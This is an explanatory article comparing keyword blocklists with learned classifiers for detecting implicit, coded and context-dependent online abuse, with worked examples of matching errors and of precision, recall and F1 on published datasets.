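# Finding implicit abuse that keyword blocklists miss: learned classifiers in content moderation

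## What keyword lists and classifiers do, and how their mistakes are counted

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform publishes, hides or removes. Platforms automate much of this work. Their simplest tool is a keyword blocklist, which flags any post containing a listed word or phrase. Many platforms also use a classifier, a model trained on example posts to give each new post a label or score for abuse. Anyone who adds a classifier to a blocklist, or replaces the blocklist with one, wants to know whether the classifier catches abuse that the blocklist misses without wrongly flagging more posts.

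A keyword list can miss abuse and flag harmless posts. Suppose a forum has put "scum" on its list. One member writes, "Another refugee family has moved in upstairs. Time to buy rat poison." Another writes, "Skim the scum off the stock before you add the noodles." Most readers would consider the first post abusive because it likens the neighbours to vermin and hints at killing them, but it contains no word that an ordinary list would include. The list therefore misses it and flags the cooking tip. The forum could add "rat poison" to the list, but the list would then also flag a post from a tenant asking which brand is safe around dogs.

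### How a list matches

The program first normalises the post, or rewrites it in a standard form. It turns capitals into small letters and may also strip accents, delete punctuation between letters and swap look-alike characters, so that "5.C.U.M" becomes "scum". Each of these steps can create new errors. A program that also deletes spaces, to catch people who write "s c u m", will find the listed word in "this desk is cumbersome".

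The filter then compares the text with the list, matching either whole words or substrings, which are runs of letters anywhere in the text. Discord, a chat service, lets each community's moderators choose for each keyword. According to Discord's *Auto Moderation* documentation, a plain keyword matches only as a full word or phrase with white space around it, and an asterisk before or after the keyword allows other characters on that side. In Discord's examples, "cat*" catches "cat-sitter", "*cat" catches "bobcat" and "\*ana\*" catches "bananas". A whole-word search for "scum" misses "scumbag". A substring search catches it, but also catches "scumble", a painter's word for a thin layer of opaque colour. No placement of the asterisk catches "scumbag" without "scumble", so the moderator has to list "scumbag" separately.

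The classic failure of substring matching occurred in 1996, when the American internet provider AOL entered the British market. Residents of Scunthorpe, in Lincolnshire, could not sign up because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. AOL responded by renaming the town in its own system, with an "o" in place of the "u", and customer support told one confused user that this was now his town's name (Tedium, 2016). Programmers still call this the Scunthorpe problem, and it still occurs. In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium said a main reason for renaming a fictional god was that content filters kept finding a racial slur in the old name.

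Language Log's *Taboo toponymy*, a post on a linguistics blog, rates substring search as much more dangerous than whole-word matching, which would not have blocked "Scunthorpe". An allow list, a second list of words that the program ignores, would also have prevented that mistake. Neither remedy helps with the cooking tip, where "scum" is a whole word, correctly spelled and used in its dictionary sense.

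Moderators can catch many spellings at once with a regular expression, a pattern that matches a set of strings. The pattern `\bsc[uv]+m\b` matches "scum", "scvm" and "scuuum", and the `\b` at each end limits it to whole words. Discord recommends such patterns for catching deliberate misspellings, but warns that a faulty one can stop every member from posting acceptable messages. For example, a vertical bar means "or", so a pattern with a stray bar at the end matches every message because the alternative after the bar is empty.

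The last step is to act on the match. Discord can block a matching message before anyone sees it, alert the moderators or bar the sender from posting for a while. According to YouTube's *Learn about comment settings*, YouTube may hold comments that contain or closely match a blocked word for up to 60 days for the channel's owner to approve, but it blocks such messages outright in live chat. Wrongly blocking a message in a fast conversation therefore does more harm than wrongly holding a comment, because the owner can still release the comment, while the conversation will usually have moved on.

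### Where lists come from

Many lists are made by hand, often by the people who receive the abuse. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hate, interviewed 19 content creators on platforms such as YouTube and Twitch and found that word filters were their main tool for moderating comments across the major platforms. One creator shared a list of more than 100 phrases, some of which were alternative spellings of the same term. *Take the Power Back* (2026) also reports that users of a basic word filter must think of every variant of a derogatory term and type it in.

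Ready-made lists save that labour, but moderators who use them rely on someone else's judgement about which words to include. Discord supplies lists of slurs and insults, sexual terms and severe profanity, and keeps their contents secret so that people can't write around them. The picture agency Shutterstock started a widely used public list in 2012. It includes terms that, as the ADL points out, LGBTQ people commonly use in an affirming way. For slurs, many researchers turned to Hatebase, a vocabulary of hate speech that came to cover more than 95 languages, according to Hatebase's *The Platform*. Hatebase retired the service in 2022 and left the site up as an archive, so studies that still draw on it use a vocabulary that has stopped growing.

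*ModSandbox* (2022) cites Reddit's own report that AutoModerator, the site's rule-based tool, accounted for 58.9% of removed content in 2021. Word lists accounted for at most that share, because AutoModerator's rules can also test things other than words.

### What a classifier does

Instead of looking up words in a list, a classifier calculates a score for each post, usually between 0 and 1. The score tends to be higher for posts that resemble the abusive ones in the training data. The operator picks a threshold and flags every post that scores above it. If a classifier gave the rat-poison post 0.83 and the cooking tip 0.06, a threshold of 0.7 would sort both correctly, whereas the keyword list got both wrong. These scores are invented, and a real classifier may do worse. The score need not be a probability, so the abusive share of posts that score 0.83 could be well above or below 83%.

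Choosing a threshold means choosing which mistakes to tolerate. YouTube offers channel owners two levels of an AI filter, Basic and Strict, and Strict holds a broader range of comments. The owner never sees a number, but switching from Basic to Strict is like lowering the threshold, because the filter then holds more abuse and probably more harmless comments too.

Twitch, a live-streaming site, gives streamers both their own blocklist and AutoMod, a machine-learning filter with adjustable strictness. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) treats a filter like AutoMod as a function that takes any text and returns 0 for benign or 1 for a violation. A word list is also such a function, so the errors of both can be counted the same way. A trained filter may still behave much like a word list. When Shukla and colleagues added slurs to hateful messages that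 AutoMod had let through, AutoMod blocked all of them.

Developers usually turn a pre-trained language model into an abuse classifier by fine-tuning or prompting it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled posts, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and describes the task in the model's input, either with a few labelled examples (few-shot) or with none (zero-shot).

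A prompt can describe qualities that a keyword list can't, such as irony or sarcasm. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested prompts built from the parts of a definition, one of which covers implicit hate speech that works through irony, stereotypes or misinformation. In *Promptimizer* (2025), YouTube creators set up their own comment filters, and one creator made a filter for sarcastic comments.

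### Explicit, implicit, coded and context-dependent abuse

Researchers don't agree on a definition of abuse. Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, compared the labels of 18 datasets and found contradictions. For example, one dataset labels humiliation and insults as "offensive language", while others count both as hate speech. Their own definition covers any hurtful language that harms, insults, demeans or intimidates individuals or groups, but excludes attacks on belief systems, countries and ideologies.

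The most important distinction for a word list is between explicit and implicit abuse. Explicit abuse contains a slur, a profanity or another word that a list would include. Implicit abuse contains no such word, so the reader has to infer the hostility, for example from a stereotype or a joke.

Some implicit abuse uses coded language, in which a group gives ordinary or altered words a hidden meaning, often to avoid detection. *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) cites forum users who wrote "skypes" and "Google" in place of ethnic slurs. A keyword list with either word on it would flag everyone who mentioned that product.

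Context-dependent abuse is abusive only given the conversation, the speaker, an attached image or background knowledge. Waseem and colleagues give the example of a comment praising someone's intelligence, which looks kind until one learns that it was a response to a beauty contestant's poor answer to a question. People also have trouble judging such posts. *Hate of the Nation*, a report for the British communications regulator Ofcom, says its analysts often could not tell whether a post was hateful because they lacked information about who had sent it and to whom.

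Waseem and colleagues distinguished explicit from implicit abuse by meaning. They defined explicit abuse as unambiguous in its potential to be abusive, and implicit abuse as language that does not immediately imply or denote abuse. *Latent Hatred* (2021) likewise defines implicit hate by its coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm and metaphor. But researchers cannot easily read tens of thousands of posts for connotation, while a word list can sort them in seconds. In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) matched three datasets against 1,532 slurs from Hatebase and 298 profanities from another lexicon, and counted any abusive post without a match as implicit. They acknowledge that this differs from the linguistic and social definitions. The absence of telltale words is still part of the usual description of implicit abuse. For example, the annotation guidelines for *ParsHate*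 (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, describe implicit hate as expressed without any explicit hate vocabulary.

If implicit abuse is defined as whatever abuse a keyword list misses, the list necessarily catches none of it. Counting the abusive posts that a lexicon misses gives only a rough estimate of how much abuse is implicit. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly Abusive Language*, treat such a count as an upper bound, since no lexicon is complete. They read 500 supposedly implicit posts from each of five datasets. On average, 14.5% contained an abusive word that their lexicon lacked (34.4% in one dataset), so a longer list would have caught them. Another 23.9% fitted none of their categories. Some of these were as short as "Ouch!", and a large part made sense as abuse only with further context, such as a link or an image.

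Sorting by keyword can also misclassify implicit abuse as explicit. If the neighbour had written "another damn refugee family" and the list included "damn", the rat-poison post would count as explicit, even though the reader would still have to infer the hostility.

### Counting the mistakes

An abusive post that the system does not flag is a false negative, and an innocent post that it flags is a false positive. The forum got one of each with "scum" on its list. Several word filter users quoted in *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of hate against disabled people, said their filters made both mistakes, hiding harmless comments and letting hateful ones through.

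To count errors, someone must first decide which posts are abusive, and people disagree about this. Waseem and colleagues report agreement of about 0.60 to 0.80 for work on harassment, offensive language and hate speech, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So some of the errors counted in any evaluation are hard cases that another reader would have labeled the same way the system did.

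As an example with invented counts, suppose readers have labelled 1,000 posts, 200 abusive and 800 innocent, and a keyword list and a classifier both process them.

| | List | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive, flagged (true positives, TP) | 80 | 160 |
| Abusive, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 120 | 40 |
| Innocent, flagged (false positives, FP) | 40 | 120 |
| Innocent, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 760 | 680 |

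The base rate is the share of all posts that are abusive, here 200 / 1,000, or 20%. It is the same for both systems because it depends only on the posts.

Recall is the share of abusive posts that the system flags, TP / (TP + FN). The list's recall is 80 / 200, or 40%, and the classifier's is 160 / 200, or 80%.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive, TP / (TP + FP). Here the keyword list has higher precision, at 80 / 120, or 67%, than the classifier, at 160 / 280, or 57%. Precision also falls when the base rate of abuse is lower, even if the system has not changed.

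The false positive rate is the share of innocent posts that the system flags, FP / (FP + TN). The list's rate is 40 / 800, or 5%, and the classifier's is 120 / 800, or 15%. People often confuse this rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision. For the list, that share is 33%.

Research papers often compress precision and recall into one number, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

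This average is closer to the lower of the two values, so a system cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the one post it rates most likely to be abusive. The list's F1 is 0.50 and the classifier's is 0.67.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, abusive and innocent posts. F1 for innocent posts is calculated as if they were the posts to find. The list scores 0.90 on innocent posts and the classifier 0.89, which gives macro-F1 of 0.70 and 0.78. Because both classes count equally, a system that ignores the smaller one gets a low score. A program that flagged nothing would label 80% of these posts correctly, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

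The classifier scores higher than the list on recall, F1 and macro-F1, but it also flags three times as many innocent posts. A higher F1 therefore cannot show that a classifier catches the abuse a list misses without flagging more innocent posts. A better test is to raise the classifier's threshold until it flags only 40 innocent posts, as the list does, and then compare recall. If the classifier still flags 130 of the 200 abusive posts, it catches 50 more than the list at the same false positive rate. If it flags only 75, the list is the better filter at that rate, and the classifier's higher recall came from flagging more posts overall.

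## Kinds of abuse that a word list cannot hold

Implicit abuse takes many forms, and some contain more wording that a list could match than others. The table has an invented example of each main type. The fictional Lorvians stand for any group that people abuse. None of the examples contains a word that an ordinary list would include. The last two columns show the class that seems to fit each example best in two published typologies.

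| Type | Invented example | Class in *Latent Hatred* | Subtype in Wiegand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | "Lorvians never pay back a loan." | Stereotypes and misinformation | Stereotype |
| Dehumanising comparison | "Another swarm of Lorvians has settled on Mill Street." | Inferiority language | Dehumanization |
| Sarcasm | "Oh good, a Lorvian is fixing the lift. I'll take the stairs till Christmas." | Irony | Sarcasm |
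| Rhetorical question | "Has anyone ever seen a Lorvian finish a day's work?" | Stereotypes and misinformation | Rhetorical question |
| Euphemism | "Lorvians are not famous for their love of soap." | Inferiority language | Euphemistic construction |
| Veiled threat | "Nice café the Lorvians have. Shame about the old wiring." | Threatening and intimidation | No close match |
| Conclusion left to the reader | "The Lorvians came in March. The burglaries began in April." | Stereotypes and misinformation | Other implicit abuse |

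Dehumanising comparisons come closest to having their own vocabulary, because the writer has to name an animal, a disease or an object, or use a word such as "swarm" that normally describes one. The wording of stereotypes varies more. Wiegand and colleagues quote four ways of saying that women belong in the kitchen, and only one of them contains the word "kitchen". A stereotype can also sound like praise, as when someone says that Jews are good at making money, so a search for negative words would miss it too.

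In the other examples, the writer never states the insult outright. The sarcastic neighbour calls the repair good news and means the opposite. The rhetorical question isn't meant to be answered, and the remark about soap understates an insult so much that it sounds almost polite. The post about the café mentions only wiring and leaves the reader to infer the fire. Readers also have to infer the accusation in the post about March and April, which makes two statements that may both be true.

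### How the typologies differ

Waseem and colleagues sort abuse along two axes, explicit or implicit and directed or generalised. Directed abuse targets a particular person, while generalised abuse targets a whole category of people. In one of their examples of implicit directed abuse, the writer tells someone called Brendan that he looks gorgeous and asks which beauty salon he visited. Anyone who writes a word list needs to know the target, because abuse of one group may share little vocabulary with abuse of another.

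*Latent Hatred* sorts posts by what they do to a group that shares a protected characteristic, such as race or gender. Four of its six classes appear in the table. The other two are white grievance, which casts the majority as the real victims of racism, and incitement to violence, which includes praise for hate groups and boasts about the in-group's power. Wiegand and colleagues sort mainly by linguistic form, so they class a rhetorical question about lazy Lorvians as a rhetorical question, while *Latent Hatred* classes it as a stereotype. They also include insults unrelated to any protected group, such as "You sing like a dying bird." They separate "perpetrator" posts, which accuse a group of crimes or other wrongdoing, from other stereotypes, and they have no class for grievance.

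People also find the classes hard to apply. For *Latent Hatred*, crowd workers agreed on the six classes less than 30% of the time, and three trained research assistants reached only moderate agreement (0.55 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect). *ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of toxic French posts, uses another list that includes feigned benevolence and arguments that imitate scientific rigour.

The mix of types depends heavily on where the posts come from. *Latent Hatred* collected tweets from the accounts of American hate groups. Of the 4,153 that its annotators first classified as implicit hate, 35% expressed grievance, 28% incitement, 25% stereotypes, 3% irony and 1% threats. In the five datasets that Wiegand and colleagues examined, perpetrator posts averaged 15.0% of the sample, other stereotypes 12.4% and sarcasm 0.4%. Jokes made up 40.8% of one dataset, which drew partly on forums for abusive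 jokes, and no more than 2.5% of any other. In the Persian tweets of *ParsHate*, 48% of implicit hate relied on a cultural or historical reference. A moderator has to read a sample of posts from a forum to learn which types matter there.

### Why a list cannot represent a combination

Since one listed term is enough to flag a post, it makes no difference what else the post contains. Consider these three posts:

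- "The Lorvians came in March. The burglaries began in April."
- "The Lorvians came in March. We held a welcome supper."
- "The burglaries began in April. Police want to hear from witnesses."

Only the first post is abusive, but every word in it also occurs in one of the other two, so any list of single words that catches it must also flag at least one innocent post. Longer entries don't help much, because the accusation comes from combining sentences that each occur whole in an innocent post.

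The same is true of real stereotypes. Wiegand and colleagues point out that swapping the groups in two stereotypes, such as "Jews are good at making money" and "women belong in the kitchen", can remove the abuse. Neither "women are good at making money" nor "Jews belong in the kitchen" is a familiar slander. No word in these sentences is abusive by itself, and the hostility depends on which group appears with which trait.

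A list also flags every post that contains a listed phrase, and no other words in the post can prevent it. If the forum lists "swarm of Lorvians", it will flag the neighbour who writes, "Please stop calling them a swarm of Lorvians." A classifier scores the whole post, so the words "please stop" can in principle lower the score.

Learned classifiers can still miss implicit abuse. *Latent Hatred* examined 100 hateful tweets that its best classifier, a 2021 model, had missed. In 19 of them, the hostility lay in how parts of the sentence related to each other, as in "I like him and he's white", where "and" implies that being white is a reason to like him.

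### What one more word costs

Adding a code word to a forum's blocklist can flag far more harmless posts than abusive ones. Suppose the word occurs in 10,000 posts a month, of which 200 (2%) are abusive. Listing it would catch at most 200 more abusive posts and wrongly flag up to 9,800 others. These are upper limits because the list may already flag some of the posts for other words.

Adding the new word can sharply lower the precision of the whole list. Suppose the forum receives 10,000 abusive posts a month, and its list flags 6,000 posts, 4,000 of them abusive. Recall is 40% and precision is 67%. If the new word flags only posts that the list had missed, the list now flags 16,000 posts, 4,200 of them abusive. Recall rises to 42% and precision falls to 26%.

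Moderators who set a minimum precision can work out how many such words they can afford. If P is the minimum, the list meets it as long as

FP ≤ TP × (1 − P) / P

where TP is the number of abusive posts flagged and FP the number of innocent ones. At a minimum of 50%, the forum can tolerate one false flag per catch. Its original list has 4,000 catches and 2,000 false flags, so it has room for 2,000 more. The code word would use up far more than that, since its 200 catches pay for only 200 of its 9,800 false flags.

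A better candidate might occur in 300 posts, 100 of them abusive, so adding it would bring 100 catches and 200 false flags. If 20 such words appear in different posts, adding them all brings 2,000 catches and 4,000 false flags, which raises recall to 60% and lowers precision to exactly 50%. To keep precision from falling further, the forum can then add only words for which at least half of the newly flagged posts are abusive. If the remaining 4,000 abusive posts contain no such words, adding more single words won't catch them at that precision. Moderators who insist on 80% precision would have to shorten the original list, because it produces 2,000 false flags and its 4,000 catches would allow only 1,000.

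A classifier that reads the rest of the post can do better, but it is also imprecise when abuse is rare. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, studied tweets in which racists used brand names and other harmless words as code for ethnic groups. They trained a simple classifier on the words around the code words. It caught 83% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 25% of the benign ones, in a sample that was about half hateful. At those rates, it would catch about 167 of the forum's 200 abusive posts and wrongly flag about 2,430 of the 9,800 innocent ones, for a precision of 6%. That is three times the precision of listing the word, but still too low for automatic removal.

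### Coded language

Unlike the other types of abuse, a code word carries the hostile meaning itself, at least for people who know the code. A blocklist can include it once someone has noticed it.

Politicians and online groups use dog whistles, which send one message to the public and another, often hostile, to an in-group. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, give the example of "cosmopolitan", which most people take to mean "worldly" but some antisemites use to mean "Jewish". If challenged, the speaker can claim the ordinary meaning.

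Algospeak is wording that people adopt to avoid automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". Many people use it to talk about suicide, sexual assault or their own sexuality because they expect a platform to suppress the plain words. A forum that adds "unalive" to its blocklist may therefore flag people who are looking for support, not abusing anyone.

People who trade in banned goods use coded euphemisms, such as "pot" for marijuana and "heater" for a gun. The euphemism about soap, by contrast, softens an insult without using code.

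The people who maintain a list have to discover a code before they can add it. Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, with more than 1,000 variant forms, from academic papers, news reports, blogs and community wikis, so they could include only codes that someone had already exposed. Ordinary readers often miss these codes. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) asked 62 crowd workers to judge 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The workers were right about whether one was present 67% of the time, and they identified it correctly 49% of the time, even with a list of options.

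Most code words also have an innocent meaning. Kruk and colleagues searched Reddit comments and speeches in the US Congress for terms from the glossary and found about 7 million matches. They used GPT-4, a language model, to classify a random 100,000 of them three times each, and kept the 16,550 that it consistently labeled as coded. They checked 400 of these by hand, and 85% were right, which suggests that at least 14% of all the matches were coded uses. The true share is probably higher, because the method discards doubtful cases. But the Reddit comments came from 45 controversial communities, so a list would probably do worse on an ordinary forum.

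The hand check also found people who used a term in its coded sense to criticise it. One was a member of Congress who warned that the campaign against terrorism might become a war against Islam.

Codes change, sometimes because moderators ban them. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, note that a group can simply invent a new euphemism once the old one is on a list. According to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026), people have moved from altered spellings to images and sounds in videos that promote eating disorders, which a text filter can't read.

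A coded term can also stop working as code once people learn what it means. In 1988 an outside group that backed George Bush for president ran an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of murder, and his name became a racist dog whistle. Critics soon called the advertisement racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that use of the name in Congress then shifted quickly from very conservative speakers to more liberal ones. A blocklist that still included his name would probably have flagged mostly critics.

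Not every code changes so fast. Magu and colleagues looked for new code words among the users they had identified and found none.

Code words can also lower the scores that classifiers give. Zhu and colleagues replaced plain terms with euphemisms and compared the scores from Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. The average score fell from 0.61 to 0.52 for sexual terms and from 0.21 to 0.18 for drugs, but hardly changed for weapons.

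### Expanding a list automatically

Software can help find abusive words. In 2018, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and colleagues, in *Inducing a Lexicon of Abusive Words*, asked five people to judge each of 1,650 negative words. They counted a word as abusive only if at least four of the five agreed, which left 551. They then trained a classifier to recognise abusive words from evidence such as dictionary definitions, labels like "derogatory", and how often the word followed "called me a" on Twitter. In tests on the hand-labelled words, its macro-averaged F1 was 81.6%. When they ran it on the negative words in the online dictionary Wiktionary, the list grew to 2,989 words.

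The expanded list worked better than the original 551 words. The researchers tested both lists on four collections of posts, using small classifiers that saw only the listed words and had been trained on a different collection. Average macro-F1 was 51% to 66% with the 551 words and 62% to 72% with the expanded list. Three general classifiers of the time, which read the whole post, scored lower than the expanded list in the same test, at 55% to 60%, partly because they had learned the topics of their training data. They could learn from one collection, for instance, that "football" signals sexism.

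The 551 carefully chosen words beat two public lists about three times as long, so length alone did not explain the gain. The two longer lists contained entries such as "bag" and "yellow". Hatebase's list included "pancake" and "Pepsi".

But the method finds abusive words, so it helps mainly with explicit abuse. Two of the collections contained a lot of implicit abuse. When the researchers counted only posts with abusive words, the expanded list's average score rose from 64% to 80% on one and from 62% to 73% on the other.

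Zhu and colleagues looked for ordinary words with a hidden meaning, and needed no labelled examples. Their program starts with plain terms such as "heroin" and finds every sentence that contains one. It hides the term and uses BERT, a language model, to predict the missing word. If none of the plain terms is among the top five predictions, the program discards the sentence as too vague, as with "Why is it so hard to find ___?", which could be about almost anything. The program then adds up the probability of each possible word across the remaining sentences and ranks the words. If "pot" often fits where "marijuana" stood, it ranks near the top.

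The researchers ran the program on 1.27 million Reddit posts about drugs and dark-web markets, a smaller collection about weapons, and a larger one about sex. They counted how many of its suggestions appeared in existing lists of slang.

| Topic | Correct in top 10 | Correct in top 20 | Correct in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 50% | 45% | 36% |
| Weapons | 40% | 45% | 20% |
| Sex | 70% | 40% | 19% |

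These figures are somewhat too low because the reference lists were incomplete. Some of the drug terms counted as mistakes, such as "mushrooms", were real slang. Still, a moderator would have to check each suggestion, and even a correct one such as "pot" would flag posts by cooks and gardeners.

The method did much worse on hate speech, producing many false matches for racial slurs in a preliminary test. Zhu and colleagues think this is because "pot" always refers to the same drug, while people use slurs loosely and interchangeably with ordinary swearwords. Other researchers have worked on hate speech directly. *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) looks for words that play the same grammatical role as known hate terms, and *IYKYK* (2025) tests whether language models can spot the in-group vocabulary of extremists.

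### How far phrases, pairs and patterns go

A blocklist entry can be a single word, a phrase, a pair of words that must both occur, or a regular expression. The forum could flag any post that contains both "Lorvian" and "burglaries". This rule would catch the abusive example but not the other two. It would also flag the harmless post "Two Lorvian families lost jewellery in the burglaries."

Longer entries usually make fewer false matches but catch less abuse. At the extreme, a forum could list every abusive post in full, which works well against people who repeatedly paste the same message but catches nothing else. Writing enough shorter combinations by hand isn't practical either, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words contains about 50 million pairs.

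Some word pairs are useful on a blocklist. In the tweets that Magu and colleagues collected, "gas" often occurred with "skypes", a code word for Jews, and few people would write that pair innocently. Racists also tended to use several code words together. The most common pair, "Googles" and "Skypes", appeared in 9.6% of the hateful tweets, so a rule that required both would miss more than 90% of them. It would also flag a tweet that the researchers marked as benign, in which the writer listed the code words to tell a racist that everyone now knew what they meant.

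Listing phrases instead of single words has the same weakness. Wiegand and colleagues sampled 50 tweets that contained the clause "homosexuality is unnatural". In 76% of them, the writer was only reporting the claim and clearly opposed it. A blocklist containing that phrase would have had a precision of at most 24% on those tweets.

Patterns look most promising for perpetrator posts, because Wiegand and colleagues expect these to use a fairly unambiguous set of verbs. A forum might try `\bLorvians?\b.{0,40}\b(steal|rob|cheat)`, which matches the group's name followed within 40 characters by one of three verbs. It catches "Lorvians will rob you blind", but also "Lorvians have built a robust economy", because "robust" starts with "rob" and the pattern does not require the word to end there. If the moderator adds that requirement, the pattern misses "robbed" and "stealing" until someone lists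 those forms too. Neither version catches accusations in which the verb comes before the name.

The shares reported by Wiegand and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many missed posts these methods could recover. Of the abusive posts without a word from their lexicon, a longer list would have caught 14.5%, another 15.0% were perpetrator posts, and 1.9% were dehumanising. If new words and patterns caught all of these, they would recover about 31% of the missed posts. Matching stock phrases for familiar jokes and stereotypes would recover some more. The estimate doesn't account for false flags, because the samples contained only posts already labelled as abusive.

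## Measuring what a list misses and wrongly flags

Counting a list's mistakes requires a test set, a collection of posts that people have labelled as abusive or innocent. The choice of posts can affect the result more than the choice of list. Yin and Zubiaga matched their list of 1,830 slurs and profanities against three sets of labelled tweets, and it caught 26% of the abusive tweets in one set and 98% in another.

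### One list, three datasets

All three datasets divide tweets into abusive, offensive and normal. In AbuseEval, a tweet is abusive if its writer seems to intend harm, and offensive if it is merely rude or profane. For the other two datasets, Founta and Davidson (named after their first authors), Yin and Zubiaga counted only hate speech as abuse. The counts below are theirs, and the percentages are calculated from them.

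| | AbuseEval | Founta | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive tweets | 2,927 | 4,965 | 1,430 |
| Abusive tweets with a listed word | 764 | 2,673 | 1,408 |
| All tweets with a listed word | 2,054 | 31,945 | 24,563 |
| Recall on abuse | 26% | 54% | 98% |
| Precision for abuse | 37% | 8% | 6% |
| Share of normal tweets with a listed word | 6% | 8% | 96% |

The Davidson column looks strange because of how the tweets were collected. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, searched Twitter for words from Hatebase, which also supplied Yin and Zubiaga's slurs. They downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users they found and drew about 25,000 tweets at random from those containing a Hatebase term. Abusive tweets without such a term could not be selected, so the dataset cannot show what a list misses. The 98% reflects little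 more than two teams using nearly the same list. Different versions of Hatebase or different ways of matching probably explain the few tweets without a match.

The dataset can show how often those users meant a listed word as hate. At least three crowd workers judged each tweet. A majority called 5% of the tweets hate speech, and the workers agreed unanimously on that label for only 1.3%. Some of the harmless tweets were in the dataset because Hatebase listed "charlie" and "bird". Davidson and colleagues concluded that anyone who must use a list should prefer a small, precise one to a large one that catches more.

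The Founta dataset has a milder form of the same problem. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, drew seven-eighths of their 80,000 tweets at random. To get more abuse, they filled the last eighth with tweets that a program rated as strongly negative and that contained a word from Hatebase or from No Swearing, a profanity dictionary. Yin and Zubiaga built their list from the same two sources, so it would catch nearly all the abuse in that eighth even if it were a poor list. About 4% of the random tweets were abusive or hateful, compared with almost half of the selected ones. At those rates, the selected eighth would supply nearly two-thirds of the abuse in the dataset. The list's recall on the random tweets alone is almost certainly below 54%.

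AbuseEval gives the most believable figure of the three. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020) created it in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!* by relabelling OffensEval, an older collection. OffensEval's compilers had searched for phrases such as "gun control" and "you are", so an abusive tweet could be included without containing a slur or swearword. But they also included tweets that Twitter's own filter had marked as unsafe, and that filter may have relied partly on words. Caselli and colleagues thought that the collection still leaned towards explicit language. If so, a list would catch less than 26% of the abuse in a neutral sample of similar conversations.

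### What the percentages depend on

Recall also depends on which list is tested and what it is used to find. Several teams have searched the OffensEval tweets for abusive words, so their results can be compared. Yin and Zubiaga's list matches 32% of the tweets that are either abusive or offensive. Caselli and colleagues used 861 strong words from the automatically expanded lexicon of abusive words and matched 56% of the offensive tweets in the smaller test portion, with a precision of 63%. Wiegand and colleagues found a word from that lexicon in 54% of the offensive tweets in the larger portion. The 861-word list is less than half as long as Yin and Zubiaga's but matched a much larger share of tweets. One likely reason is that Caselli and colleagues reduced words to their stems, which lets a single entry match several forms. The lexicon also covers insults that are neither slurs nor profanities.

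Caselli and colleagues read the 240 offensive tweets in the test set and found a slur or profanity in 154. Even a perfect list, with every such word in every spelling, would therefore have a recall of only 64%. They calculated that its F1 would be 0.78 if it made no false flags. The best system in the 2019 contest built on these tweets, a fine-tuned language model, reached about 0.75. A classifier that barely matches a perfect list on such a collection may have learned little more than the list's words.

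The share of abuse that contains a listed word varies just as much across other datasets. Wiegand and colleagues checked eight datasets against one lexicon and found a listed word in 33% of the abusive posts in one dataset and 77% in another. They excluded the Davidson dataset because they regard it as a dataset for distinguishing between uses of potentially abusive words.

The list's precision in the table is low mainly because it flagged tweets that were offensive but not abusive. In Founta, 23,755 of the 31,945 flagged tweets (74%) were labeled offensive, and only 5,517 (17%) were labeled normal. If a platform bans offensive language as well as abuse, the list's precision rises to 72% on AbuseEval, 83% on Founta and 84% on Davidson. If a platform allows offensive language, the figures in the table apply. The people who build a test set have to decide whether offensive language counts as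 a violation before anyone labels a post, because that decision can change the measured precision tenfold.

Abuse is also much more common in these datasets than on most platforms, which raises the measured precision. In AbuseEval, about 21% of tweets are abusive, and the list flags 26% of those and 12% of the rest. If those rates held on a platform where 1% of posts were abusive, then in every 10,000 posts the list would catch 26 of the 100 abusive ones and wrongly flag about 1,140 others, so its precision would be about 2%. The rates would probably be different on a calmer platform, where people swear less, but precision measured on a dataset with twenty times as much abuse still does not predict a list's precision on live posts.

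### Choosing the test posts

Test posts need to be chosen without using the list. Similarly, if a classifier's scores decide which posts people label, the test set will lack the abuse that the classifier scores as harmless.

A random sample satisfies this rule and gives fair estimates of every rate, but it requires a lot of annotation. Founta and colleagues put the share of abusive tweets between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the kind of abuse. To find 100 abusive posts, annotators would have to read about 3,300 posts at 3% and about 100,000 at 0.1%.

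Boosted random sampling supplements a random sample with posts that are more likely to be abusive. The extra posts could come from user reports or from arguments about a heated topic, so they need not contain a word on the blocklist. Each source has its own bias. Users can report only what they recognise, so reports will contain few coded posts, and a topic search finds mostly the stereotypes associated with that topic. The evaluator should keep the two parts separate and calculate overall rates from the random part, but the extra posts are still useful for studying which kinds of abuse a system misses.

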